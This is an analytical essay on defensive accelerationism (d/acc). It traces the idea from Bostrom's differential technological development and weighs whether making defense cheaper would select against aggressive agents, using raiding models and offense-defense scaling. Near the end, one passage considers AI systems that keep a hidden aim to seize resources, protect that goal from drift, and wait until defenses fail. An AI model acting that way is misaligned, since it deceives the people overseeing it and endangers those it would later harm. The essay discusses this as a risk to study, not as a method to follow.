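# Defensive accelerationism as a way to select against aggression

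## Where defensive accelerationism came from and what it proposes

Defensive accelerationism, usually written d/acc, is a proposal to speed up the development of protective technologies, such as vaccines, clean indoor air, software that resists break-ins, and communications that keep working through a war. Its supporters want these technologies to arrive before the attacks and accidents that would make them necessary, and without giving anyone control over everyone else. The name comes from Vitalik Buterin's *My techno-optimism* (2023). Buterin co-founded Ethereum, a blockchain, which is a shared ledger that many computers maintain together with no central operator, and the whole proposal reflects a distrust of central operators. The "d" stands first for defensive, and then for decentralized, democratic and differential.

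### An older idea about the order of inventions

"Differential" has the longest history of the four. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks*, surveyed ways humanity might go extinct or permanently ruin its prospects, and he doubted that bans could deal with the dangers of new inventions. If a technology is feasible and commercially attractive, one of the world's many independent powers will probably build it, and nobody can watch all of them. An imperfect ban may be enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, since a few violations cause limited damage, but a single violation could kill everyone if the ban covered a microscopic machine that copies itself in the wild.

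Bostrom thought people could influence how fast technologies develop and potentially their order. He proposed slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up the beneficial ones, "especially those that ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies", and called this policy differential technological development. In biotechnology, it meant doing more research into vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and delaying the development of biological weapons as much as possible.

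Twenty years later, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, brought the principle into the academic study of responsible innovation and suggested using it to guide research budgets, regulation and philanthropy. Their coauthor Anders Sandberg also wrote a plainer account, *Differential Technology Development*, which finds a precedent in ancient China among the followers of the philosopher Mo Zi. They tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbors, but they also taught siege defense and went to the aid of cities under attack, hoping to make aggressive war impractical. His modern examples include the seat belt, which makes crashes less deadly without otherwise changing the car. Sandberg acknowledges the method's limits, noting that lessons in siege defense are unlikely to abolish war.

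Buterin describes d/acc, for readers who already know this literature, as a "re-branding" of differential technology development with more weight on liberal and democratic values. But the change is more than a re-branding. Bostrom counted surveillance among the technologies worth promoting. He wanted superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to come early because it might help with the other dangers. He also thought a coalition of states might have to use force against a country that refused to control a world-ending technology. These proposals require people to trust whoever carries out the surveillance and uses the force, and Buterin looked for protection that doesn't depend on such trust.

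### The quarrel over speed

A dispute among technologists about whether technology should advance faster or slower prompted his essay. In May 2022 a Twitter user using the pseudonym Beff Jezos announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. The name made fun of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible with limited means. Many of them worry about catastrophes from AI. "We decided to troll them a bit", Jezos recalled in *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), a recorded conversation.

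The doctrine itself was earnest. In July 2022 Beff Jezos and bayeslord, in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, described companies and states as large organisms that compete for resources, and capitalism as a form of intelligence that directs resources to the organisms most useful to civilization. No regulator can model such a system well enough to steer it, they argued, so the best course is to leave it free to adapt and help it along. They rested part of this on a result from population genetics, Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. In their statement of it, the average fitness of a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance of fitness within it:

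rate of change of average fitness ∝ variance in fitness

Selection can't improve a population whose members all do equally well. The founders of e/acc argue that regulation slows improvement by making companies and technologies more alike. But the theorem only describes how fast a population adapts. It doesn't guarantee that people will be glad to live with the fittest companies or machines, so the founders rely on what they call "faith" in the process.

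The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) brought similar views to wide attention that October in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which put Jezos and bayeslord at the top of its list of "patron saints". He argued that markets and technology form the techno-capital machine, a term he took from the philosopher Nick Land, and described it as an upward spiral of growth in which the most productive ideas win out. He called "existential risk" one of the names used by a six-decade campaign against technology. He also wrote that slowing AI would lead to deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented were "a form of murder".

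Calls for that slowdown were common by then, according to TechSpot's *Marc Andreessen publishes manifesto*, and even Elon Musk and OpenAI head Sam Altman agreed that something should be done.

Buterin published his answer on 27 November 2023. He illustrated the dispute with three pictures of a traveler. Opponents of technology see safety behind and dystopia ahead, accelerationists see dangers behind and utopia ahead, and Buterin sees dangers behind and several paths ahead, some good and some bad. He agrees with the accelerationists that technology has done enormous good (he points to a century of rising life expectancy, with only small dips during the two world wars) and that even a decade's delay would do great harm. He disagrees with them about who chooses the path. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol. Solar panels became cheap because decades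 of worry about the climate led engineers to work on them and governments and companies to fund the research. He thinks the pursuit of profit alone would not have led to either result.

Buterin objects that the other camp's plans tend to leave a few people with a lot of power. OpenAI had just provided an example when its five-member board tried to fire Altman and would not explain why, and the staff sided with him. Buterin also ran informal polls on social media, asking whether people would prefer highly advanced AI to be controlled by a single body with a ten-year head start or delayed ten years for everyone. The majority chose delay in all nine polls, which covered three platforms and three possible monopolists. He concedes that the samples were small. The results support his fear of monopoly, but they are no evidence for acceleration, since most respondents preferred delay.

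Buterin also wanted a third position for reasons of morale. As he heard it, safety advocates were telling AI developers to stop, while e/acc supporters were telling them they were already heroes. He wanted to give developers something to build and ask them to be selective about what.

### What the proposal says

Buterin (2025) gives his shortest definition of defensive accelerationism in *d/acc*, a follow-up essay from January 2025. He proposes building technologies that shift the offense-defense balance toward defense without handing more power to central authorities.

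The offense-defense balance is how much an attacker must spend to succeed, compared with how much a defender must spend to stop the attack. For example, a bicycle thief with pocket cutters can get through a thin cable lock in seconds and use the same cheap tool on any number of such locks. To cut a hardened steel lock, the thief needs a power grinder and a few noisy minutes in which passers-by might intervene. The steel lock costs the owner a little more, but the thief must spend much more on tools and take a greater risk, so the balance shifts toward defense.

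A world in which defense is easy loses fewer lives and less property, but Buterin argues mainly that it makes freer government possible. Switzerland gives its cantons large powers and settles major questions by referendum, and he credits its survival partly to good political strategy and partly to mountains. Steep terrain also helped the stateless peoples of Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia, keep their independence. Nothing comparable lasted on the open Eurasian steppe, where an army could ride in from any side. These examples are selective, and mountains are an odd model for a technology program because nobody had to pay for them and invaders could not invent a way to remove them. Castles also show that defensive technology does not always promote freedom, since a castle protected its lord and helped him rule everyone outside it. Buterin recognizes this, and says that he means defense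 in the manner of Switzerland and not of "the lords and castles of medieval feudalism". His definition therefore needs the word "decentralized" to exclude castles.

Buterin sorts defensive technology into four domains, two in the world of atoms and two in the world of bits. The two physical domains differ in scale. Large-scale physical defense includes missile shields, but Buterin thinks resilient infrastructure is more underrated, such as satellite internet like the service that kept Ukraine connected after the Russian invasion, or ways for people to survive when long supply chains fail. Small-scale physical defense is for now mostly biological, and includes air filtering, cheap tests, early detection of outbreaks and fast vaccines.

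Buterin divides defense in the world of bits into two kinds, based on how easily reasonable people could agree on who the attacker is. When someone breaks into a bank account, the attacker is clear, and he calls protection against such attacks cyber defense. It includes secure chips in phones, hardened operating systems and zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to let a person prove one fact, such as citizenship, without revealing anything else. When the harm is a misleading claim, people will dispute who is attacking whom, and he calls the remedies information defense. His favorite example is Community Notes, the system on Twitter that attaches readers' corrections to a post if people from across the political spectrum rate them as helpful.

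Buterin's category of defensive technology has loose boundaries. He admits that one could accuse him of shoehorning some of the information tools into "defense", since they mainly help well-meaning people reach agreement. He also grants that some technologies fall into more than one category. Nuclear weapons favor attack, for example, while he classes nuclear power as neutral. He compares "defense" to "freedom", a word that is still useful even though people disagree about exactly what it covers.

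In January 2025 Buterin added a second axis to the chart of domains, running from "survive" to "thrive". He reasoned that safety alone does not make a good world, and noticed that the tools for surviving and flourishing are often closely related. Solar panels and batteries keep a town running when the grid fails, and they also drive clean economic growth. Research on how viruses linger in the body after Covid may also bear on Alzheimer's disease and aging. The second axis makes d/acc more attractive but also less selective, because a technology that helps its owner thrive will usually help its owner grow, whether or not it helps defense.

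### What happens when one part is missing

Buterin explains why he insists on the combination by removing its parts one at a time. Without "defensive", it becomes a decentralized version of e/acc, in which everybody gets powerful technology of every kind. This may prevent a dictatorship by a particular group. But where attack is easy, catastrophe remains a constant danger, and eventually somebody may offer protection, gain power by doing so and keep it permanently.

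Without "decentralized", the program becomes safety through central control. He quotes a hypothetical scheme in which everyone wears a tag that uploads encrypted video and sound for machines to interpret. He objects that the danger often starts at the center. He cites three examples from Covid: research funded by several governments may have caused the pandemic, the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus is airborne, and mandates provoked a lasting political backlash. The first is only a possibility, and he words it as one. The other two show that central bodies made bad mistakes, but not that they created the risk.

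Dropping "acceleration" from defensive accelerationism would mean trying to hold technology back. That would forfeit the benefits of growth, and Buterin thinks it would also be unstable, because in any world short of a totalitarian one, those who cheat and find deniable ways to advance will get ahead of those who comply. He grants that restraint has worked in some cases, such as nuclear non-proliferation, but does not think it can work forever.

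People in AI safety gave the reply to Buterin's first essay that he found most compelling. They told him that half a century would be enough to build all these defenses, but that strong AI may be only a few years away, so somebody must also slow the dangerous work. In 2025 he conceded much of this and looked for regulation he could support, chiefly legal liability and, if something stronger proved necessary, an emergency pause on AI hardware. He still opposes concentrated power. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) objects to the idea that "good" AI companies should race ahead and build powerful AI first.

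Others have taken up the program under the same or a similar name. Matt Clifford's *Introducing def/acc at EF* (2024) announced a London cohort for founders of defensive technology companies at Entrepreneur First, a startup incubator. Buterin's essay inspired the cohort, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers organization that interviewed Buterin. In November 2024, Buterin and others ran *d/acc Discovery Day* at Devcon, the Ethereum developers' conference, with themes from pandemic prevention to neurotechnology.

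### From freedom to selection

Buterin argues mainly about freedom, safety and governance. He asks which technologies let people live without fear of one another and without a master. Those technologies also raise a question about selection, which is how they would affect the mix of actors in the world over a long time.

An agent here is any actor that competes for resources and persists or copies itself: a state, a company, a group or an AI system. Selection is the process by which traits that help agents survive, grow or attract imitators become more common, whether or not anyone wants them to. For example, restaurants near a busy railway station can pay the rent if they serve quickly, while slow ones close and newcomers copy the survivors. After ten years, nearly all the food near the station is fast, although nobody planned it and many neighbors may regret it.

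Buterin sometimes argues from selection. He opposes slowing technology down on the grounds that cheats get ahead. In the 2023 essay, he also warns that, given any degree of competition, civilizations that let machines take charge would outperform those where humans insist on control. He comes closest to connecting selection with defense when he writes that where defense is hard, the likely outcome is a war of all against all and then rule by the strongest. He does not make the general claim that easier defense would make aggressive agents rarer.

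Writers who study selection among future agents have mostly worked separately from d/acc. Guive Assadi, for example, uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future that competition pushes in a direction almost no one would have chosen. Yet both subjects go back to the 2002 paper in which Bostrom named differential technological development. Its appendix describes an evolutionary whimper, a slow disaster with no attack or explosion. Bostrom reasons that machine minds could copy themselves almost instantly, so evolution among them could run very fast. The activities it favors may not be the ones that people value. Agents that spend part of their resources on unproductive pursuits, whom he calls hobbyists, would then fall behind agents that spend everything on getting more resources.

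If property rights were enforced almost perfectly, the hobbyists would keep their possessions, though their share of the total would shrink. Without such enforcement, Bostrom expects them to lose their possessions and die out. He proposes steering evolution deliberately, for instance by taxing agents that have no hobbies. He thinks this can work only if a single agent stands at the highest level of organization, perhaps a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence, because otherwise societies that don't support hobbies will outcompete those that do.

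Buterin's program would appeal to anyone who dislikes the idea of a world government. If defense became easy enough, agents could keep what they have without a world government to guard it, and those that live by seizing things would find little they could take. But easier defense would not stop the share held by the types we value from shrinking. Bostrom thought that if the types we do not value became dominant enough, the lost potential could amount to an existential disaster even if everyone's property were safe.

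## How cheaper defense could select against aggressive agents

An aggressive agent is one that gains resources by seizing or destroying what others hold. To get from Buterin's program to a future with fewer such agents, and a better future as a result, one has to accept six premises:

1. People can identify protective technologies in advance.
2. Funding can bring those technologies sooner.
3. The technologies make attack unprofitable.
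4. Unprofitable attack shrinks the share of aggressive agents.
5. The defensive advantage lasts.
6. The competition that remains does not favor equally unwelcome traits.

Most of these premises can be partly true. If funders misjudge one technology in three, the other two may still protect people, and an advantage that lasts fifty years is worth having even if it then disappears. The premise about the share of aggressive agents connects technology to selection. If it is false, better locks still reduce burglaries but not the number of would-be burglars.

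### Three ways to avoid a future nobody chose

Selection matters here because competition can lead to a world that hardly anyone would have chosen. Assadi calls this an evolutionary future in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* Whether a future counts as evolutionary depends on what the dominant actors would have chosen before the competition took effect. The survivors' views are a poor test because they will probably approve of the result, as he says in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*. An evolutionary future can be good or bad. A compromise that leaves every party somewhat dissatisfied does not count as one, because the parties agreed to it, and neither does a world full of elections and markets that somebody set up on purpose. His main historical example is the spread of farming, which nobody decided on and which left early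 farmers hungrier and sicker than foragers.

Assadi names three conditions that could each prevent such a future, and he finds it hard to see what else could. A world government could use its monopoly on force to ban practices that give a competitive advantage but that people do not want. Separate powers could also agree to ban them, if they coordinated well enough. For example, in the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licenses, divided the water into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. They monitored one another and needed no outside authority.

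States find such agreements harder to keep. Assadi, drawing on the political scientist James Fearon, imagines two countries that agree the first would have a 60 percent chance of winning a war between them. They could avoid the war by dividing whatever is in dispute in that proportion. But the deal would make the first country stronger, and nothing would stop it from demanding more.

The third condition is a strong defensive advantage, which requires neither a ruler nor a promise. If the first country could not take the remaining 40 percent by force, the second would not need to trust it.

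This departs from the stricter view in Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that only a single power at the top could steer evolution. Bostrom expected that any lesser power that gave up some output to protect the kinds of life it valued would become marginal, go extinct or be forced to abandon the policy. Strong defense protects well against extinction and outright coercion, but it does not keep such a power from becoming marginal.

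Assadi turns his three conditions into a lower bound on probability:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

The formula assumes that competition will prevail if all three conditions are missing, and it ignores the chance that humanity goes extinct first. Suppose, for illustration, that the first two probabilities are 0.7 each and the probability of strong defense is 0.1. The bound is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 44 percent. Raising the probability of strong defense to 0.3 lowers the bound to about 34 percent. Only the lower bound has changed, so the difference does not measure the value of defensive technology. The formula leaves out worlds that have excellent defenses but still end up in a state nobody chose.

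Assadi does not recommend a program of defense. He warns that a world government could become a permanent tyranny, and he is wary of trying to bring about any of the three conditions without considering other risks. He also raises a doubt that applies directly to d/acc. The more one believes that competition, rather than decisions, shapes history, the less one should expect from a decision to prevent competition.

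### Shelter and selection

Assadi reasons that if a strong defensive advantage lets agents ignore their competitors without losing their say over what happens, competitive pressure may not shape the world, even without coordination. He offers the Andamanese, hunter-gatherers on islands in the Indian Ocean, as a possible precedent. Farmers displaced similar peoples from good land on the major continents, but for a long time no farmers had ships that could reach the most remote islands. Distance protected the islanders as a strong defense would, and some of them still live by foraging.

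In the Hear This Idea interview, Assadi gives a stranger example, in which every state owns an antimatter bomb that could blow up the entire world. A state that declined to build ruthlessly competitive digital minds could threaten to use its bomb if a state that had built them attacked. Assadi credits the researcher Lukas Finnveden with noticing how odd it is to call such a weapon defensive. Assadi's own working test, which avoids the label, is whether agents can protect their resources without great constraints on what they do with them. This test is demanding, since a country that stayed safe only by keeping half its people under arms would fail it.

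He is unsure whether such a condition will ever hold. The expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another, but not for tens of billions of years. Until then, a defender in space might see attackers coming from far off, but might also have to stop very fast projectiles from any direction. Even if technology ends up favoring defense, people might have to give up consumption now for security in the distant future.

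A group can be safe from attack without aggressive agents becoming rarer. The Andamanese kept their way of life while farmers went on winning nearly everywhere else, and their safety had no effect on who won on the continents. Their islands sheltered them, but selection against aggression requires attackers to fare worse, and an island they never reach doesn't have that effect.

### Switzerland and Zomia as evidence

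Buterin's leading examples of free institutions thriving where defense is easy, Switzerland and the highlands of Zomia, have the same limitation. Buterin thinks the best situation combines easy voluntary trade with difficult invasion, and he finds both in Switzerland and in island states. Trade is important because few people would want the kind of security the Andamanese had, which depended on isolation.

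Switzerland became much less aggressive without any change in its terrain. Around 1500, Swiss infantry were among the most feared soldiers in Europe. They hired themselves out to foreign rulers and fought for control of Lombardy. A homeland that is hard to invade also makes a good base for invading others. After a French army beat them at Marignano in 1515, the Swiss largely gave up expansion, though their men served in foreign armies for centuries more. This better fits the idea that unprofitable attack discourages attackers than the idea that mountains make people peaceful. The mountains also did not stop the French from occupying the country in 1798 and imposing a new constitution.

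Zomia is a hilly region the size of Europe, spread over parts of seven Asian countries. According to Scott (2009), in *The Art of Not Being Governed*, its peoples spent two thousand years fleeing the slavery, conscription, taxes, forced labor, epidemics and wars of the states around them. Scott writes that they produced a surplus but did not spend it on kings and monks, and that their societies stayed fairly local and non-hierarchical. This supports Buterin's claim that hard terrain can shelter free people. It is weaker evidence that hard terrain makes people free, because those who most wanted to avoid states had a reason to move there. Terrain was also just one part of their defense. They lived scattered, moved often and farmed in ways that made it easier to leave, so an army that reached them found little to carry off.

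Zomia is a discouraging case for the idea that easier defense selects against aggression. The valley states beside this enormous refuge kept conscripting and taxing the people who had stayed, and they did not become less inclined to conquer. In recent decades, modern states have absorbed most of the hills as well. Distance from a conqueror also does not guarantee freedom at home. In discussing the Chinese proverb that the sky is high and the emperor far away, Buterin himself grants that local strongmen can steal and oppress where no distant power enforces the law.

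His counterexample, the Eurasian steppe, comes closer to showing selection. No group there could hold its ground, so those that did not conquer risked being conquered, and a taste for conquest was an advantage. But this doesn't show that the taste would have faded if mountains had later made the land easier to defend.

### A model of raiding

A simple model makes the requirements clearer. It is an illustration, and its numbers do not come from any real conflict. An agent can raid a neighbor. The raid costs c and succeeds with probability p, and a successful raid wins goods worth v. The average gain from a raid is therefore

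pv − c

and raiding spreads when pv exceeds c. Let v be 10 and c be 4, so that raiding breaks even at p = 0.4. If raids succeed six times in ten, the average raid gains 2. If better defense cuts the success rate to three in ten, the average raid loses 1.

| Situation | p | v | c | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak defense | 0.6 | 10 | 4 | +2 |
| Slightly better defense | 0.5 | 10 | 4 | +1 |
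| Strong defense | 0.3 | 10 | 4 | −1 |
| Strong defense, richer target | 0.3 | 20 | 4 | +2 |
| Strong defense, cheaper attack | 0.3 | 10 | 2 | +1 |

Defense changes the direction of selection only when it pushes p below the threshold. Lowering p from 0.6 to 0.5 spares many victims, but raiding is still profitable and still spreads, though more slowly. The threshold depends on what else the raider could do. If the 4 units spent on a raid would earn a profit of 1 in peaceful work, raiding is the better choice only when p is above 0.5. Good opportunities for peaceful work therefore help defenders by raising the threshold.

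The effect of wealth is less certain. Buterin wants tools that help people thrive as well as survive, but thriving neighbors are worth more to rob, and doubling v cancels the entire gain from better defense. Assadi quotes his research supervisor, Ben Garfinkel, who replied that prosperity increases the spoils but also makes potential robbers more content with what they have. Garfinkel argues from empirical evidence that people become satiated quickly enough for conflict to lose its appeal. Assadi cautions that this depends on present-day human psychology, which could change. An agent that valued its millionth unit of wealth as much as its first would never be satiated.

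In the model, defense can also select against aggression without being strong enough to protect a community from repeated raids. At p = 0.3, raiding loses money, but a community that faced ten raids would have only about a 3 percent chance of repelling them all. It is safe only if raiders notice the odds and decide not to attack.

The model so far has one kind of raider and one kind of target. If only half the targets improve their defenses, raiders can attack the other half, where p is still 0.6, much as the valley states went on living off the valleys. The Course Correct's *You don't understand the offense-defense balance*, an essay critical of "naive defensive acceleration", goes further and describes a defense that reduces the harm another attacker would suffer from its own attack. Its imaginary Countryland walls off its borders to stop an invasion by Nationplace. A third country, Stateground,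 has secretly stockpiled a contagious pathogen but has never used it for fear that the disease would spread back to its own people, and the wall removes that fear. In the raiding model, the wall lowers p for Nationplace and c for Stateground.

The essay puts the new balance with Nationplace at 3 to 1 in favor of defense and the balance with Stateground at 50 to 1 in favor of attack. The geometric mean of the two defensive advantages, √(3 × 1/50), is about 0.25, so attack has a four-to-one advantage overall. The Course Correct leaves open whether an average is the right way to combine conflicts, and the example is contrived, since it needs a wall that stops germs. But p and c do differ between pairs of opponents, so a claim that some technology makes attack unprofitable is incomplete unless it specifies the attacker and the target.

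They also depend on relative strength. Defense can offset a large difference in wealth. Assadi notes that North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's GDP but far more than a twentieth of its influence, because it has nuclear weapons and can shell Seoul. The more technology favors defense, the faster one country would have to outgrow the others before it could overwhelm them. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin worried that AI could bring growth that fast. AI systems that all grow exponentially at the same rate keep the same relative strength, but if growth is faster than exponential, a small lead keeps widening, and a defense that works against equals may fail against the leader.

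### How the share of aggressors could fall

If defense becomes good and widespread enough that the average raid loses money, aggressive agents may die out, attract fewer imitators or change their behavior.

Elimination is the channel that most resembles natural selection. To extend the illustration, suppose every agent earns 20 a season from ordinary work, raiders also make one raid each, and each group grows in proportion to its income. This leaves out what victims lose and what defenders spend on defense. With weak defense, raiders finish the season with 22 and peaceful agents with 20, so the ratio of raiders to peaceful agents rises by 10 percent. With strong defense, raiders finish with 19, and the ratio falls by 5 percent. After fourteen seasons of strong defense, a population that started as half raiders is about one-third raiders. If the defense then fails, raiders are back to half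 the population within eight seasons.

Fourteen seasons is a long time to keep losing money, so elimination should work best on agents that cannot stop, such as a program that copies itself and attacks by a fixed routine, or a ruler whose followers expect plunder. It also requires stable conditions. Assadi observes that technology has recently changed too fast for the practices best suited to one level of technology to become dominant before the next level arrives. He thinks deliberate choice and imitation shape the modern world more than differential survival does.

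That makes imitation important, and imitators can be badly informed. At p = 0.3, three raiders in ten gain 6 units and seven lose 4. If newcomers see only the successful raiders, raiding could spread for some time while losing money on average. For imitation to select against raiding, failures have to be public. A company that repels an intruder without disclosing it protects itself, but the next intruder doesn't learn that the attempt failed.

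Defenders also need other people to imitate them. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Buterin's program relies on people who build only the technologies that meet its criteria and give social approval to others who do the same. That culture may have to outlive its founders. The post says a culture that reproduces itself this way is possible but extremely difficult to build.

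Agents can change their behavior much faster than selection can remove or replace them. Raiders stay home when they see that attacks are less likely to succeed. Potential victims also respond to their prospects. Bostrom predicts that powers which expect to lose a competition may cut back on the activities they value before anyone overruns them. If so, better defense should bring some of its benefits as soon as those powers believe it will protect them.

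Some attackers act out of fear. Before Countryland builds its wall, it must spend 3 units to attack for every unit that Nationplace spends on defending, but 6 units to defend itself for every unit that Nationplace spends on attacking. Both options are expensive, but attacking is cheaper, so a country that doesn't want conquest might still strike first. Better defense could remove that reason to attack without changing what Countryland wants.

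The Course Correct nevertheless doubts that defensive technology will deter much, and credits peace more to statecraft than to innovation. Deterred aggressors may also find other methods. Bostrom notes that powerful agents can rob others openly, through a coup or a series of small assaults, or more subtly, by influencing governments to pass laws in their favor. Defenses such as air filters and secure software don't protect people against laws that transfer their property.

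### Peaceful conduct and dormant aims

Deterrence, the fastest of these channels, also stops selection against raiders, because selection acts only on differences in how agents fare. A raider who stays at home earns 20 a season, the same as a peaceful neighbor, so the ratio of raiders to peaceful agents stops changing. In the illustration, the raiders' share falls from half to a third in fourteen seasons if they keep raiding despite the defense, but stays at half indefinitely if the defense deters them. Deterrence prevents more raids, but the would-be raiders remain and can start again as soon as p rises above 0.4.

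Whether the fourth premise is true therefore depends on what counts as an aggressive agent. If aggression means seizing things, a deterred raider is no longer aggressive, and the premise is true almost at once. If it means wanting to seize things, deterrence may stop selection against it. While the defense holds, conduct may be all that matters to the neighbors. But a population whose raiders are only deterred depends much more on the defense lasting than one that has lost its raiders.

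Aims may survive a long period in which nobody acts on them. Assadi describes a strategy, which he traces to the researcher Carl Shulman, for groups whose values put them at a disadvantage. They could compete as hard as everyone else for now, keep their goals intact and pursue them once they are safe from rivals. He presents this as hopeful, and it is for people with good values, but a conqueror could use the same strategy, living peacefully until the neighbors' defenses fail. Bostrom likewise considers agents that survive competition by keeping their real inclinations "perpetually suppressed".

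Human preferences can also lag far behind circumstances. Bostrom points out that if people wanted as many descendants as possible, men would donate all the sperm they could and women would become egg donors. Most people don't want this, because their inclinations evolved under other conditions. He expects that preferences would catch up if technology and society stopped changing, perhaps through a direct desire for offspring or a strong aversion to birth control. An inclination to take things by force might likewise persist for many generations after the conditions that rewarded it had gone.

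Selection could still act against dormant aims if holding them drains resources. A state that hopes to conquer its neighbors later has to maintain an army it cannot use, and trading partners who suspect its intentions may trade with others instead. If such states lose 1 unit a season this way, they decline exactly as fast as raiders who keep raiding at a loss. Aims that no longer serve any purpose may also disappear, as Assadi suggests by comparing the future evolution of digital minds to whales and dolphins losing their feet.

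Death also helps among humans, because leaders die and their successors often disagree with them. An ambition that nobody can act on therefore lasts only if each new generation adopts it. AI systems might not change in this way. Assadi notes that they need not age, and that they could protect their goals with error correction or return to an earlier version of themselves if those goals began to drift. He is describing a civilization that wants to preserve its chosen values, but an AI system that wanted to take what others hold could preserve that aim by the same means, and could lose very little while it waited for a defense to fail.

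## Telling defensive technologies from offensive ones in advance

Anyone who wants to speed up protective technologies has to recognize them while they are still plans or prototypes. The LessWrong post *Beyond defensive technology* raises a doubt about this by asking whether an anti-missile missile is the same as a missile. Both are guided rockets that destroy what they hit. Whether the anti-missile missile counts as defensive depends on the definition of "defensive".

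### What "defensive" can mean

A technology is defensive by intent if the people who build or buy it want protection. It is defensive by use if most people who have it use it to protect themselves. It is defensive by cost if, once a defender acquires it, an attacker must spend more than the defender did to regain the earlier chance of success. It is defensive by shared effect if attacking becomes less profitable when both sides have it. In the raiding model, this means the raider's average gain, pv − c, falls even though raiders have the technology too.

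Published definitions differ on what makes a technology defensive. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, define defensive applications as AI systems "designed or utilized to protect, detect, and respond to threats", so either intent or use is enough. The international relations scholars Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, look only at cost, comparing what an attacker must spend on forces to take territory with what the defender has spent on forces to hold it.

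Claims about intent are hard to check. According to Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, some theorists hope that states can infer one another's intentions from the forces they choose, while others think this can't work because aggressors have reason to disguise their intentions. Intentions can also change when a new government inherits the weapons. How a technology has been used is harder to fake, but an invention that does not exist yet has no record of use.

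A funder choosing in advance therefore has to rely on cost or shared effect. Shared effect suits d/acc better because the cost definition assumes that only the defender has the new technology, while Buterin wants most of these technologies to be open to everyone, including attackers.

### Cases where the meanings disagree

In 1983 Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a program to intercept Soviet nuclear missiles in flight. Its intent was defensive, but it failed on cost. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) cites it as a failed attempt to shift the balance toward defense, since the United States invested heavily but a shield without holes proved unfeasible and offense stayed dominant. Reagan's adviser Paul Nitze set a sensible standard in 1985 when he said that adding defenses had to be cheaper than adding the missiles to overcome them.

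Reagan's proposed missile shield might have been more dangerous if it had worked than if it had failed. Hendrycks and colleagues include an anti-missile system among possible "superweapons" because a country that could stop every retaliating missile could strike first without fear. If both sides had perfect shields, neither could destroy the other with missiles, and the shared effect of the technology would be defensive. But the two countries would first have to get through the years when only one of them had a shield. Reagan offered to share the technology with the Soviet Union, but Mikhail Gorbachev did not believe him.

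Vaccines look much easier to classify, but the same vaccine could serve defense or attack, depending on who gets it. Even The Course Correct accepts that starting a successful pandemic becomes much harder where everyone can readily get vaccines and treatments. But if only one government had a vaccine, it could immunize its population in secret and then release the disease, much as Countryland's wall freed a neighbor to use its pathogen. In January 2025 Buterin imagined an outbreak in 2042 in which the instructions for making a new vaccine are public and any modern medical facility can follow them. Publishing the instructions this way removes most of the danger of one government having the vaccine alone.

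In *Making defensive technology offensive*, a short talk at Devcon, Bhupatiraju (2024) calls cryptography "an inherently defensive tool" because it hides information from adversaries. This is right if we compare the effort each side needs. A phone can encrypt a message in a fraction of a second, while breaking a well-made cipher by trial and error would take longer than anyone could wait. But encryption protects whoever holds the key. When ransomware gangs encrypt a hospital's files and sell the key back, the hospital is the one that needs to break the encryption. Encryption still favors defenders when both sides have it, since the gang must first break in by other means and the hospital can restore its files from a good backup. But it also hides the messages of people planning an attack, so it protects aggressive agents as well as their targets.

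Drones show how far a technology's use can differ from its design. Ukraine has almost no navy, yet it cheaply destroyed a quarter of Russia's Black Sea Fleet, as Buterin notes in his 80,000 Hours interview, *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*. Ukraine sank ships to defend itself against an invasion, but another country could use the same methods to blockade a peaceful neighbor. The Conversation's *Purely ‘defensive weapons’?* argues that no weapon is purely defensive, using the example of the anti-tank missiles that Barack Obama considered sending to Ukraine. Such missiles can stop an invading column, but invaders can also use them to protect themselves from the defender's tanks.

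A vulnerability scanner is a program that searches software for flaws an intruder could exploit. Defenders and attackers can run the same scanner, unmodified, on the same software, whether to fix the flaws or to break in. Knowing who built the scanner and why does not help to classify it as defensive or offensive. The classification depends on its effect when both sides use it, which depends on how much searching each side does.

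### How the amount of investment changes the answer

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) treat an attacker's expected success as a function of both sides' investments. They find that the ratio of what an attacker must spend to what the defender has spent can change as both invest more. Older definitions often treat this ratio as fixed, so if an attacker needs 3 million dollars to beat a defender who has spent 1 million, the attacker should need 6 million to beat one who has spent 2 million.

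Their simplest model concerns software flaws. A system contains N flaws. The attacker puts in A units of effort and the defender D units, and each unit finds one flaw. The two sides search independently, and the defender repairs whatever it finds. On average the attacker ends up with

usable flaws = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first factor is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share of all flaws that the defender has missed. Suppose the system has 10 flaws and both sides make the same effort:

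| Effort on each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender missed | Usable flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 2 | 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 4 | 4 | 60% | 2.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

At low effort, the two sides mostly find different flaws, so more searching gives the attacker more ways in. Beyond 5 units of effort, the defender has found so many flaws that further searching by both sides leaves the attacker with fewer ways in. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

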